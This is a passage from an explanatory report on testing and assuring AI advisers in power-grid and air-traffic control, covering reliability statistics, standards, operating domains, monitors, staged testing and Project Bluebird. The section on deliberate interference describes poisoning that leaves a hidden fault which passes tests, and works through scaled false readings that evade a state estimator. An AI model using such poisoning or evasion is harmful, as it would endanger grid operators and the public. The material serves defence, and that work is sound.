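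A hundred control rooms running identical software would accumulate 34 years of operation in about four months. But if they all go through the same heatwave, they mostly test the software under the same conditions.

### The case against very strict claims

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to confirm ultra-high dependability, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, in a system that relies on complex software. They showed that an observer with no prior knowledge who watches software run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

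They also examined one of the usual shortcuts, which is to fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. The gains shrink over time because the common faults show up first and the rest take ever longer to find. In one command and control system, testing the program for almost 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Several teams can write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explain why voting does not help much in proving that software is reliable. They describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three AI models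 trained on the same grid records would have even more in common than programs written by separate teams.

Butler and Finelli saw two ways out, and liked neither: accept a lower reliability target, or stop trying to prove reliability by experiment.

However, their argument is about software that acts many times a second, and they make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. In their example, the software must fail in no more than one of a billion ten-hour missions, and each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing would take over a million years for software that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 months for software that handles one input a day.

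The switching adviser is this kind of slow system. If the control room has 50 overloads a year, it would take 60 years to see 2,995 real ones. At the pace Kroposki gave for automated outage studies, a computer could simulate that many in 90 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made such testing feasible, but they still questioned whether to trust the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that marks the answers. If the grid company's records give the wrong rating for A–C, a simulator built from those records will mark the adviser's mistake as correct.

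They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, though other writers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can carry out. Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence laboratory, takes a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

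### Where learned models strain the assumptions

The zero-failure rule assumes that each test is independent of the others, that test conditions match real use, and that the software stays the same. All three can fail with ordinary programs, but the last two are harder to meet with learned models.

Whether the tests are independent depends mainly on how testers collect the cases. If 250 of 299 overloads come from one hot week, with the same lines out and the same towns drawing power, the adviser has faced far fewer than 299 separate problems. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests are related, a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is probably because a perfect record may only show that the tests kept repeating one easy case.

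It is hard to make tests match real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software is reliable only in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for carrying a reliability figure from one environment to another. With a conventional program, an engineer can at least read the rules to see what it will do with a new input. A learned model's behaviour comes from its training examples, so if the grid changes and no longer resembles them, the model can fail in ways that nobody can find by reading it, and its earlier test results no longer apply.

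Retraining breaks the third assumption. ERCOT's forecasting tools retrain daily, so each day's models are, strictly speaking, new software with no operating record. ERCOT can still measure how well the retraining procedure performs over many days, and that may be enough for a forecast. It would not be enough for a function that has to work almost every time, because a bad batch of data could produce a bad model on the day of an emergency.

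### What conservative Bayesian methods add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how the supplier's earlier products performed or how carefully its engineers worked. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and an overly optimistic assessor can overestimate the system's reliability. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the results as "the most pessimistic reliability claims allowed" by the evidence.

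Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any tests, that the switching adviser fails in no more than 1 of 10,000 overloads. The control room needs only 1 in 1,000. The worst case consistent with this belief puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad adviser is hardest to catch. After n independent tests without failure, the probability that the adviser meets the target is at least:

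0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

The conservative method reaches 95% confidence after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. If the assessor was only 50% sure at the start, it takes 3,270 tests, more than the zero-failure rule requires.

Most of the saving comes from the initial 90%, so someone has to justify that figure. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a supplier's last n products all met their target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%, provided the new product closely resembles the old ones. Few AI suppliers could show that even one earlier model failed less than once in 10,000 emergencies. Salako and Zhao find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, testing is futile, since even good results will eventually lower that confidence.

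Researchers are extending these methods towards the problems that learned models raise. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than a failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists work on software that has changed since its earlier operation and preliminary work on classifiers. The work on changed software could help with retrained models, but one version requires the assessor to have grounds to believe that the change was an improvement.

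### The standards for AI in safety functions

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI that works inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that engineers use to design a safety function.

The report sorts AI by usage level and by technology class. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it, for example by causing more emergencies. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so that it cannot affect it. The technology class depends on how well safety methods can cover the AI. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. They cannot fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill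 the gap. No such set of methods is known for Class III.

The switching adviser would be at level C, since a bad recommendation could overload a line and force the line's relay to act. If the control room let the adviser replace the relay's logic, the adviser would move to level A and need different evidence, even though its accuracy would be the same.

A successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It covers the same three uses, with more detail on machine learning. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. Buyers should check whether ISO/IEC has published the requirements before writing them into a contract.

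### Can an AI ever perform a safety function?

Some engineers would argue that no AI should ever perform a safety function, because safety functions need very low failure rates and tests cannot show such rates for complex software, which includes learned models.

The argument is too broad, because it would also rule out conventional software that industries already use for safety. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines of the time let engineers rely on safety software as long as they did not assume it failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. The argument also applies the SIL 4 requirement to every safety function. A SIL 1 function on demand needs 29 successes in a row, and a SIL 2 function needs 299. A small frozen model with a narrow task and a trustworthy simulator could reach those numbers.

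The objection is stronger at SIL 3 and above, and for continuous operation at any level. Developers of conventional software can support a strict reliability claim with design reviews, proofs about the code and decades of experience with similar products. Less of this evidence exists for a learned model, so the claim depends more on tests, and the assumptions behind those tests are less certain. A learned model should not currently be the only safeguard against a disaster, although ruling this out permanently would go too far.

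Most designers avoid the problem by setting a modest target for the AI and a strict one for an independent safeguard. Littlewood and Strigini recommended much the same for software in general. Suppose the AI proposes something dangerous in 1 of 100 overloads, and the safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 of those proposals. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 overloads. Testing them together would take about 300,000 overloads. Testing them separately takes 299 tests for the AI and 2,995 for the safeguard, though the confidence that both claims hold may then be as low as 90%.

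The saving disappears if one cause can defeat both parts. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous proposals come from a false breaker reading that the check also uses. The check will pass all of those, and a dangerous command will get through about once in 1,000 overloads, a hundred times as often as calculated. Tests may not reveal this. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed the versions failed independently would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. IEC therefore requires designers to assess what the layers share, including whether they are physically separate and use different technology.

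An AI controller can also make accidents more likely by relying on its safeguard too often. A trip that fails once in 100 demands allows one accident a century if the plant needs it once a year. If a poor AI controller causes a demand every week, the same trip allows an accident about every two years. IEC asks plants to compare the real demand rate with the rate their risk analysis assumed, and this check is urgent when an AI changes how the plant runs.

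Some harms have no independent safeguard that can meet the strict target. The relay on A–C keeps the line from burning by disconnecting it, but if B–C is already open, town C loses power. A relay also can't supply generation that was never ordered because of a bad forecast. In these cases, the control room has to reduce the AI's authority until a person or a conventional system can prevent the harm in time.

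## The conditions and data under which the AI can be trusted

A run of 299 successful tests supports the switching adviser only in conditions like those of the tests. Engineers write those conditions down as an operating domain, the stated conditions under which someone has shown that the AI works. For infrastructure, the statement has to cover the plant's configuration, the ranges of load and weather, the health of the sensors, the time available and the behaviour of other parties. One for the switching adviser might look like this, with invented figures:

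| Condition | Inside the domain | How the control room checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Lines A–B, A–C and B–C in service, the second A–C line in or out | Breaker positions, compared with the flow on each line |
| Load | Town B 300 to 700 MW, town C 150 to 350 MW | Substation meters |
| Weather | −10 to 35 °C, no ice on the lines | Weather stations |
| Sensor health | Every reading less than 10 seconds old, flows at each substation balancing to within 10 MW | SCADA server |
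| Time | At least 10 minutes left on the line's rating when the advice appears | Timer that starts with the overload alarm |
| Other parties | No neighbouring control room is switching to relieve the same lines | Telephone |

The overload on A–C falls inside this domain. The towns draw 600 and 300 MW, the second A–C line is out, and the operator has about 15 minutes. If the storm also took out A–B, the adviser would be outside its domain, even if its next recommendation looked sensible.

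These limits come from the tests, so they may be narrower than what the equipment can withstand. They also interact. Splitting each of the six conditions into only three bands gives 729 combinations, so 299 tests leave at least 430 untried. The owner has to choose tests where heavy load, heat and a missing line coincide, or narrow the domain. Records seldom help with such cases because, as CISA notes, safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial data.

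### Four problems with inputs

Bad input can mean four different things, and the control room needs a different monitor for each.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare input | Both towns near their record load on a Sunday, which the training records contain twice |
| Input outside training | Town C draws 400 MW, when the records stop at 350 |
| Drift | Town C installs solar panels, so a hot afternoon no longer brings the demand it used to |
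| Falsified input | A–C carries 400 MW and the screen shows 300 |

CISA describes drift as a loss of accuracy caused by data unlike the training data or by changes to production processes. That definition covers both the second and third rows, but they are worth separating because the solar panels can make a forecast badly wrong even when every input resembles the training data.

A monitor can warn the operator when the AI's inputs are rare in its training data. It searches the training records for cases similar to the present loads, temperature and outages, for example within 5% on load and 3 degrees on temperature, and warns the operator if it finds fewer than 20. The count can mislead if the designer leaves out a relevant variable. For instance, a public holiday may match an ordinary day on load and temperature, so a monitor that doesn't compare the type of day could miss that the conditions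 are rare.

**Inputs outside training.** The simplest monitor compares each input with the lowest and highest values in the training data. It misses odd combinations of ordinary values, so engineers add a measure of joint distance. For two inputs it is:

d² = (b² − 2rbc + c²) / (1 − r²)

Here b and c are the distances of the two loads from their averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread), and r is the correlation between the loads. Suppose town B averages 500 MW with a standard deviation of 80, town C averages 250 MW with a standard deviation of 40, and the correlation is 0.9. Today's loads of 600 and 300 MW are each 1.25 standard deviations above average, and d is 1.3. Loads of 600 and 200 MW are also each 1.25 standard deviations from average, but d is 5.6 because the two towns' loads nearly always rise and fall together. If the loads follow a bell curve, d exceeds 3 in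 only about 1% of ordinary cases.

The measure covers only the inputs the model receives, so it won't detect a new generator that nobody has added to the network model. Some engineers also train several models on different samples of the records and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but models that share a gap in their data can give the same wrong answer.

Any of these monitors needs a threshold, and a tight threshold produces false alarms. CISA asks owners to compare the false alarms they expect with how often the real problem occurs. For example, an hourly forecast runs 8,760 times a year. If its monitor gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and the forecast really leaves its domain five times a year and the monitor catches all five, operators will see about 93 warnings a year, of which roughly one in 19 is real, and will soon stop reading them.

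**Drift.** Input monitors can't find a changed relation between input and outcome. The monitor has to wait for the outcome, calculate the error and keep a running total:

total today = the larger of 0 and (total yesterday + today's error − allowance)

Suppose forecast errors average 2% and the allowance is 3%. The total stays near zero and soon falls back after a single bad day. If a new factory raises the daily error to 5%, the total grows by 2 points a day and reaches an alarm level of 10 on the fifth day.

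Five days is acceptable for a daily forecast, but the switching adviser handles only about 50 overloads a year, so five cases take more than a month to collect. Even then, once the operator opens B–C, nobody can observe what would have happened with it closed. A monitor also needs separate totals for different hours, or it would miss a problem like the evening errors in ERCOT's forecast for large customers.

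CISA gives an example of checking outputs instead, in which a statistical test flags outliers in the downtime a maintenance model predicts. In a plant where three days is normal, the test would catch a prediction of 300 days but miss a wrong prediction of three.

**Falsified inputs.** A control room can check for falsified readings because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it. Substation C receives 400 MW from A, delivers 300 MW to the town and passes 100 MW on to B. If someone changes the A–C reading to 300 MW, the readings at C are out of balance by 100 MW. Large control rooms run this check with a state estimator, a program that finds the voltages and flows that best fit all the measurements and flags any reading that fits badly. It detects faulty meters as readily as forged readings, but only if the other readings are correct.

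### Texas, February 2021

The winter storm that Kroposki uses to open his case for AI in the control room is also a hard test of any operating domain. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), which the federal energy regulator FERC ran with NERC, has the exact figures for the grid that ERCOT manages:

| Winter demand in Texas | MW |
|---|---|
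| Forecast peak for a normal winter | 57,699 |
| Record before the storm, January 2018 | 65,750 |
| Forecast peak for an extreme winter | 67,208 |
| Actual peak, 14 February 2021 | 69,871 |
| Estimated peak on 15 February without measures to cut demand | 76,819 |

The actual peak exceeded the extreme forecast by 2,663 MW, or 4.0%. (The inquiry gives 2.9%, which is inconsistent with its own megawatt figures.) The last row, which is 14.3% above the extreme forecast, better measures demand during the storm because operators were disconnecting customers by then.

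Planners set the "extreme" forecast only high enough that the real peak had a 10% chance of exceeding it. If that figure is right and winters are independent, the chance that the peak exceeds the forecast at least once in ten winters is 65%. An owner who sets the limit of an AI's operating domain at the same level should expect conditions to exceed it about once a decade.

Supply differed more from the plan than demand did. ERCOT's worst-case scenario allowed for 13,953 MW of lost generation and still left 1,352 MW in reserve. During the storm, an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable for more than two days. ERCOT had based its assumption about typical outages on the previous three winters, which left out the damaging cold spells of 2011 and 2014. It also did not run a case that combined extreme demand, extreme outages and little wind. FERC and NERC calculate that running this case before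 the winter would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died.

A demand model trained on earlier Texas winters would have had no example above 65,750 MW. One common type, built from decision trees, predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it could not have predicted demand above that record. A model that fits a curve could have, by assuming that demand keeps rising with cold as it did in milder weather. That assumption might have been adequate for demand. A model predicting outages would have needed the 2011 records, and even those were a poor guide, because the unplanned outages that built up across the wider region the inquiry covers were more than four times as large in 2021 as in 2011.

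Disconnecting customers normally relieves a power shortage, but FERC and NERC found that during the storm the cuts also shut off power to gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations. A model that had learned the usual effect of such cuts would have overestimated the relief, even if every sensor had been working.

The model could still have been useful if someone had been checking whether it was within the range of its training data. Grid operators had early forecasts of severe cold, and any predicted demand above the 2018 record was a sign that the model was outside that range. A simple range check would have shown this before the worst night. The check could not have produced a better demand forecast, and what the control room does at that point depends on its fallback plan.

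Meter data from the storm is also awkward to use for training. On 15 February the meters recorded the electricity customers received, which was far less than they wanted. A model trained on the raw readings could learn that extreme cold lowers demand. Engineers have to replace the blackout hours with estimates, or drop them and lose the most informative days in the record.

### When the neighbours have AI too

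Suppose a power line can carry another 100 MW, and two neighbouring control rooms each have an AI adviser that relieves its own overload by shifting 60 MW onto that line. Either shift alone leaves 40 MW to spare, but both together overload the line by 20 MW. Each adviser may have passed every test, because the tests assumed that the other control room took no action.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a larger version of this problem at RAND, an American research institute. It adapts an existing mathematical game in which generator operators choose how much power to produce and load aggregators (companies that bundle customers' demand) choose how much to take. All of them lose if production and consumption don't match. At each step, the program picks one operator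 at random to reconsider its choice. That operator chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(T × payoff of a), so the best action is the most likely, but bad ones still have a small chance of being chosen. A higher T makes mistakes rarer.

The researchers represented AI in four ways, one at a time. In the first, AI-enabled operators could consider every possible action, while the others considered only actions close to their current one. In the other three, AI-enabled operators got more frequent turns, lost communications half as often, or had a higher T. The number of AI-enabled operators ranged from one of each type to twelve of each, with extra cases in which six operators of a single type had AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 steps.

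Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. With one adopter of each type, the grid's total score rose slowly towards its best level, near zero. With three of each, it reached that level faster and mostly stayed there. From six of each upwards, more and more runs dropped towards a much worse level, around −4.5 million, and none that settled there recovered. Tapia and colleagues attribute this to rare bad choices. An operator with the full range of actions occasionally makes a huge change, and the next operator may be of the wrong type, or too constrained, to correct it. Operators with fewer actions available make small mistakes that others can correct.

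RAND's popular summary of the work instead says the slip occurred because operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The working paper doesn't support this explanation. It says those operators kept the grid steady.

When the researchers also limited the model's AI-enabled operators to nearby actions, the score stopped falling and settled at about −970,000. This was still far below the average of roughly −15,000 in runs with few adopters.

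The result is weak evidence about real grids. The "AI" in the model is a longer list of options with deliberate random errors, not a system trained for the study. The model has no transmission lines to overload, so it can't show a cascade. Tapia and colleagues failed to fully reproduce the original game, and the high level from which their runs fell does not appear in the original results. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it gives no usable figure for how many AI operators a grid can tolerate.

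Even without the simulations, the two 60 MW shifts show the narrower point that a model valid on its own may be invalid among others like it. The danger grows if neighbouring control rooms buy the same product, since identical models tend to give the same answer at the same time. The operating domain should therefore include other parties, though no sensor measures them. A control room can find out what its neighbours run only if they tell it, which is a good argument for RAND's proposal that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. Neighbours that know what the others run can then test their tools together in one simulator.

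### Deliberate interference with data

An attacker can corrupt the records a model learns from, which is called poisoning, or the measurements it receives while running. A poisoned model may be accurate in nearly every situation but wrong in one the attacker has chosen. It can still pass every test if the test cases come from the same archive as the training data.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, that poisoning can come from outside the company, through a supplier's model, a shared dataset or an update. One compromised product can give many otherwise independent organisations the same hidden fault. They also list reference documents as a route for poisoning. This route and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text) matter most for language models.

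Defences against poisoning are mostly good record-keeping. CISA tells owners to keep training data within their control, restrict and log who can change it, and keep a known good state to restore from. A control room can also compare samples of its archive with a separately kept record, such as billing meters, and hold back test cases that never passed through the archive. Frequent retraining leaves less time to notice corrupted data. If a model learns only from the last ten days of data, as ERCOT's forecasting tools do, then ten days after a sensor goes wrong, all of its readings in the training data are wrong.

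False measurements that agree with one another are harder to catch than a single forged reading. If every reading in the triangle is multiplied by five-sixths, the screen shows 417 MW on A–B, 333 on A–C and 83 on B–C, with the towns drawing 500 and 250. The sums balance at both towns, so the state estimator flags nothing. The loads match the towns' averages exactly, so the distance measure is zero. A–C appears to be within its 350 MW rating but actually carries 400. The adviser proposes nothing, which would be correct if the readings were true. A wrong scaling factor in a software update could produce the same readings without any attacker.

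More checks on the same readings won't help, so the control room needs a measurement that reaches it by another route and preferably depends on a different physical effect. CISA suggests that staff learn to check AI output against alternative sensors, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and against their own senses. On line A–C, a temperature sensor clamped to the wire would be enough. Heating rises with the square of the current, so a line at 400 MW gets 44% more heat than one at 333 MW. Wind and sun also affect the wire's temperature, so the sensor can reveal large falsifications but not small ones. The neighbouring company's meter on the supply into A would show 900 MW while the control room's screen shows 750 MW, and an attacker would have to break into a second company to change the meter's reading.

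An independent sensor is no use as a check if its signal passes through the same RTU as the sensor it checks, or if the same maintenance account can alter both signals. Its reading also has to reach someone who will act on it. If engineers feed the reading into the adviser as one more input, the model may learn to give it almost no weight, because it normally adds no information to the other inputs.

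### One-way transfer

The AI can become a route into the control network. Where data has to cross to business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, holding areas where staff can inspect what goes through. The strictest form of one-way transfer is a data diode, in which a light source on the control side sends readings down a fibre to a detector on the other side. The detector cannot transmit, so even a compromised AI cannot send anything back along that fibre.

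With a diode, the receiving side can't request a lost reading again, so the sender has to repeat data or number the messages to reveal gaps. The diode also doesn't check whether readings are true, so it passes on the false 333 MW just as it would the true 400 MW. The adviser's recommendation still has to reach the operator, and if the model runs inside the control network, new versions of it have to get in. An adviser that sends no commands can use a separate screen, but one that sends them needs a connection back into the control network, which removes much of the diode's protection.

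### Retraining

Retraining is the obvious way to correct drift, and CISA advises owners to refine models continuously with new operating data. It also advises them to validate models in simulation before deployment, which is hard when the model keeps changing. Suppose a factory opens in town C and the adviser, after 299 successful tests, begins to misjudge the town's evening load. Engineers can retrain it, but the 299 results apply only to the old version.

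Most of the work in repeating the tests is updating the simulator to include the factory, adding cases that reflect the change, and having someone check the marking. The simulator can run 299 cases in minutes. If the same 299 cases are used every time, developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will eventually fit it to those cases.

Retraining can also discard patterns that the earlier model had learned. A model trained only on the previous ten days would have had records from 4 to 13 February for the Texas peak of 14 February. Those records included several days of worsening cold, so it might have adapted faster than a model fitted to ten mild years. By March, its training data would no longer have included the storm.

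Engineers can avoid some retraining by giving the model changeable facts as inputs instead of having it learn them. If the adviser receives each line's rating as an input and the tests have varied that input, an engineer can enter a new rating after a line upgrade without retraining the model. The factory is harder to handle because it changes how people use power. There the owner can narrow the conditions in which the adviser is used, for instance by excluding weekday evenings, until a new version is ready.

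How often to retrain a model should depend on what it is allowed to do. The control room can reasonably retrain a forecasting model every night if its errors show up within a day, provided the previous version is kept and the two are compared before the new one goes into use. The switching adviser should stay frozen because its mistakes are too rare to correct by trial, and a slightly outdated model with known limits is safer than a new one with no test record. If the adviser's drift monitor raises an alarm, the control room should reduce the adviser's authority, then retrain and retest it before restoring that authority.

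## Testing in stages before authority is granted

After engineers retrain the switching adviser, it should repeat the tests it passed before anyone relied on it. CISA tells owners to start with quick, crude tests on dedicated equipment, then test on realistic systems outside production, and only then connect the AI to the live plant. For the adviser, this gives seven steps. The thresholds below are invented. A control room should set its own thresholds before testing starts, because a failure is easier to explain away once people have seen it.

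| Step | What happens | Go on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The adviser receives archived data from past overloads | Every proposal keeps all lines within their ratings | It crashes or misreads gaps in the data |
| Simulator | It acts on a simulated grid | 2,995 varied overloads end safely | The simulator proves wrong, which cancels its results |
| Hardware in the loop | Real control equipment runs a simulated grid | Every answer arrives within 60 seconds | A command reaches the wrong breaker |
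| Shadow mode | It receives live data, and its output affects nothing | 299 live overloads pass without a dangerous proposal | It makes one dangerous proposal |
| Advice to a few operators | One desk sees the advice | Operators have time to check every proposal | A bad proposal gets past the check |
| Limited authority | It may open B–C by itself in set conditions | 299 of its own actions end safely | A flow misses the prediction by more than 25 MW |
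| Wider authority | The control room relaxes one condition at a time | Each extension passes the steps it affects | Any earlier reason applies |

If the adviser fails, it should go back to the earliest step that could have caught the fault, and the case that exposed the fault should be added to that step's tests.

### Replaying the past

In replay, engineers give the adviser the readings that the control room had at the moment of each past overload, and check its proposal with a power-flow calculation. Replay needs few resources and is repeatable, and engineers can use it to quickly find software crashes and proposals that would overload another line.

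Suppose an operator once relieved an overload on line A–C by raising the output of a power station near town C, but the adviser would have opened line B–C instead. The archive records only what followed the operator's choice, so it can't show what would have followed the adviser's. Scoring the adviser by how often it agrees with operators doesn't solve this, because an overload can have two good answers, and operators sometimes choose a bad one.

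### Filling the gap with simulated overloads

A simulator can show the consequences of the adviser's choice, and it avoids the wait for real cases. At the 50 overloads a year assumed so far, 299 real cases would take six years. If the adviser instead served a larger region with two overloads a day, the 299 successes that the zero-failure rule requires for a failure rate below 1 in 100 would take about 150 days, and the 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 would take about four years. A 150-day run starting on 1 October would end in February and include no summer afternoons.

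Live testing is even weaker at finding faults that appear only in rare conditions. Suppose one overload in 100 comes on a very hot day with both towns near the top of their range, and the adviser gets half of those wrong. It would still have a 22% chance of passing 299 live overloads in a row, because so few would fall on hot days. In a simulator, engineers can run 299 of these hot-day overloads, and an adviser with this fault would almost certainly fail within the first ten.

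If all 299 succeed, the engineers can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 100 hot-day overloads. Because these make up 1 in 100 of all overloads, they add at most 1 failure in 10,000 to the overall rate. This estimate depends on knowing how common such days are. If they become three times as common, that maximum triples to 3 in 10,000.

The survey *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026) lists the same use of simulators for rare events in aviation, with two conditions: review by specialists and a measure of how much of the possible range the tests have covered.

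Success in simulation is only as reliable as the simulator. Before counting it as evidence, engineers should show that the simulator's line ratings, breaker positions and loads match the plant's. They should then replay operators' actual switching in the simulator and compare the flows it calculates with meter records. Some of these comparisons must use events that its builders did not use to tune it, preferably including the worst day on record, because a simulator that is accurate on ordinary days can be wrong in a heatwave.

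How accurate the simulator must be depends on the decision. Opening B–C reduces the flow on A–C to 300 MW, which is 50 MW below its rating, so a simulator error of 25 MW would not change whether the proposal passes. The same error could change the result for a proposal with a margin of only 10 MW. Engineers should therefore count a simulated success only when the margin is larger than the simulator's known error.

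Live overloads are still valuable because each one tests the simulator, whatever the operator decides to do. In 150 days the control room would collect about 300 comparisons between predicted and measured flows. Using the overloads to test the simulator may be better than using them to grade the adviser.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a British research partnership between NATS, which runs most of the country's air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It tests AI agents on exams that NATS wrote for trainee controllers, inside a digital twin of the airspace that London Area Control manages.

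The twin uses data from more than 20 million flights since 2016 and runs up to 200 times faster than real time, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). It combines a standard physics model of each aircraft type with learned corrections, and varies the values slightly for each flight. Real controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or how fast its pilot will respond, so the agents shouldn't know these things either. Pepper and colleagues warn that without this variation, a learning system tends to memorise exact flight paths and then does badly on real traffic.

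*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes exams for AI agents that control air traffic. Trainee controllers take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in an invented sector called Medway. The agents could practise on copies of these exercises, but the team hid the exam exercises from them. Each agent then controlled traffic in three 30-minute exams while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor read the reports and graded four skills. The exams did not cover radio communication or human factors.

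The team examined two agents. Hawk follows rules the team drew from expert interviews, and Falcon uses an optimiser to search for efficient routes.

| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

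A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill, so both agents failed, and Hawk failed again in August. Neither agent's safety report recorded aircraft coming closer than the permitted minimum, so a computer that counted only such losses of separation would have given both full marks. But instructors teach trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot reacts late. The assessor found six cases where Hawk had not ensured this, plus one unsafe instruction.

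The switching adviser needs to be marked in the same way. If the test covered only line loads, opening B–C would count as a success, but an examiner who checked whether both towns would keep power after one more fault would mark it down.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with the air traffic trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon, who leads the work at NATS, gave a partly different explanation of the first failures. He said the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with a real-time exam. He blamed processing power rather than the agent's method, and did not name the agent. The published retest covers only Hawk, which improved after the team changed that agent's rules to spot conflicts earlier.

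To check whether examiners grade consistently, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they agreed as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees'. That is good enough to make the exam meaningful, but a borderline grade could still depend on which instructor gave it.

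To check the twin, the team fed it the instructions that trainees had given in 46 runs on the college's simulator and compared the flight paths. They allowed an error of 2.5 nautical miles sideways or 500 feet vertically, half the minimum separation. In the three exams, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the team checked the others by hand. This shows that the twin reproduces the college's simulator, as the exam requires, but it does not show whether the twin reproduces real traffic.

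Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out the evidence needed for the wider claim. They compare the stored data with the real airspace, then the twin's replay with the stored data, and finally the twin's predictions with the replay, so that engineers can tell where an error entered. They don't yet claim that the twin has passed these tests. It cannot represent holding patterns, it treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an exact speed, and its data exclude emergency flights. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and intrusions into the airspace to future work.

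Three exams also provide little evidence of reliability. By the zero-failure rule, three clean runs are compatible with failure in up to 63% of exams. At its top speed the twin could run 299 exams in 45 minutes, but instructors would need 150 hours to watch them at normal speed. Carvell and colleagues hope to develop numerical scores from the instructors' comments, which would remove the need for instructors to watch every exam if the scores catch the same faults. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another agent that is to take a version of the same exam.

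### A competition on simulated grids

The best-known test programme for grids is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE runs with partners. Each entrant writes a program that must keep a simulated grid supplied as production and demand change. The grid had 20 lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

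On both tracks of the later 2020 contest, four of the five best teams used reinforcement learning. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a review of the results, reports that all of these teams' programs simulated their best candidate actions before choosing one, so even the winners did not rely on the trained model alone. It also reports that second place on one track went to a simple expert system that simulated actions from a fixed list of 200. A control room should put a program like that through the same tests as its AI, because if the AI does no better, the extra work of assuring a learned model brings no benefit.

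The contests show only that a program can run a simulated grid. They include no substation equipment, live data or operators. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described the research as still at its very beginning and noted that entrants had partly tailored their methods to the contest.

### Real equipment, simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator calculates the current on A–C and feeds a matching signal to a real relay and RTU. The SCADA server polls the RTU, the adviser reads the server, and any command goes back to a real output that opens a simulated breaker. Engineers can then cut a communications link, delay the readings or restart the server and see how the adviser responds.

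This step finds faults that a pure simulation misses. The server may list the B–C breaker under the number the substation uses for A–B, so a correct proposal opens the wrong line. The adviser may also take two seconds to answer on a developer's machine but two minutes on the control room's older one. Bluebird had this kind of problem with real-time planning.

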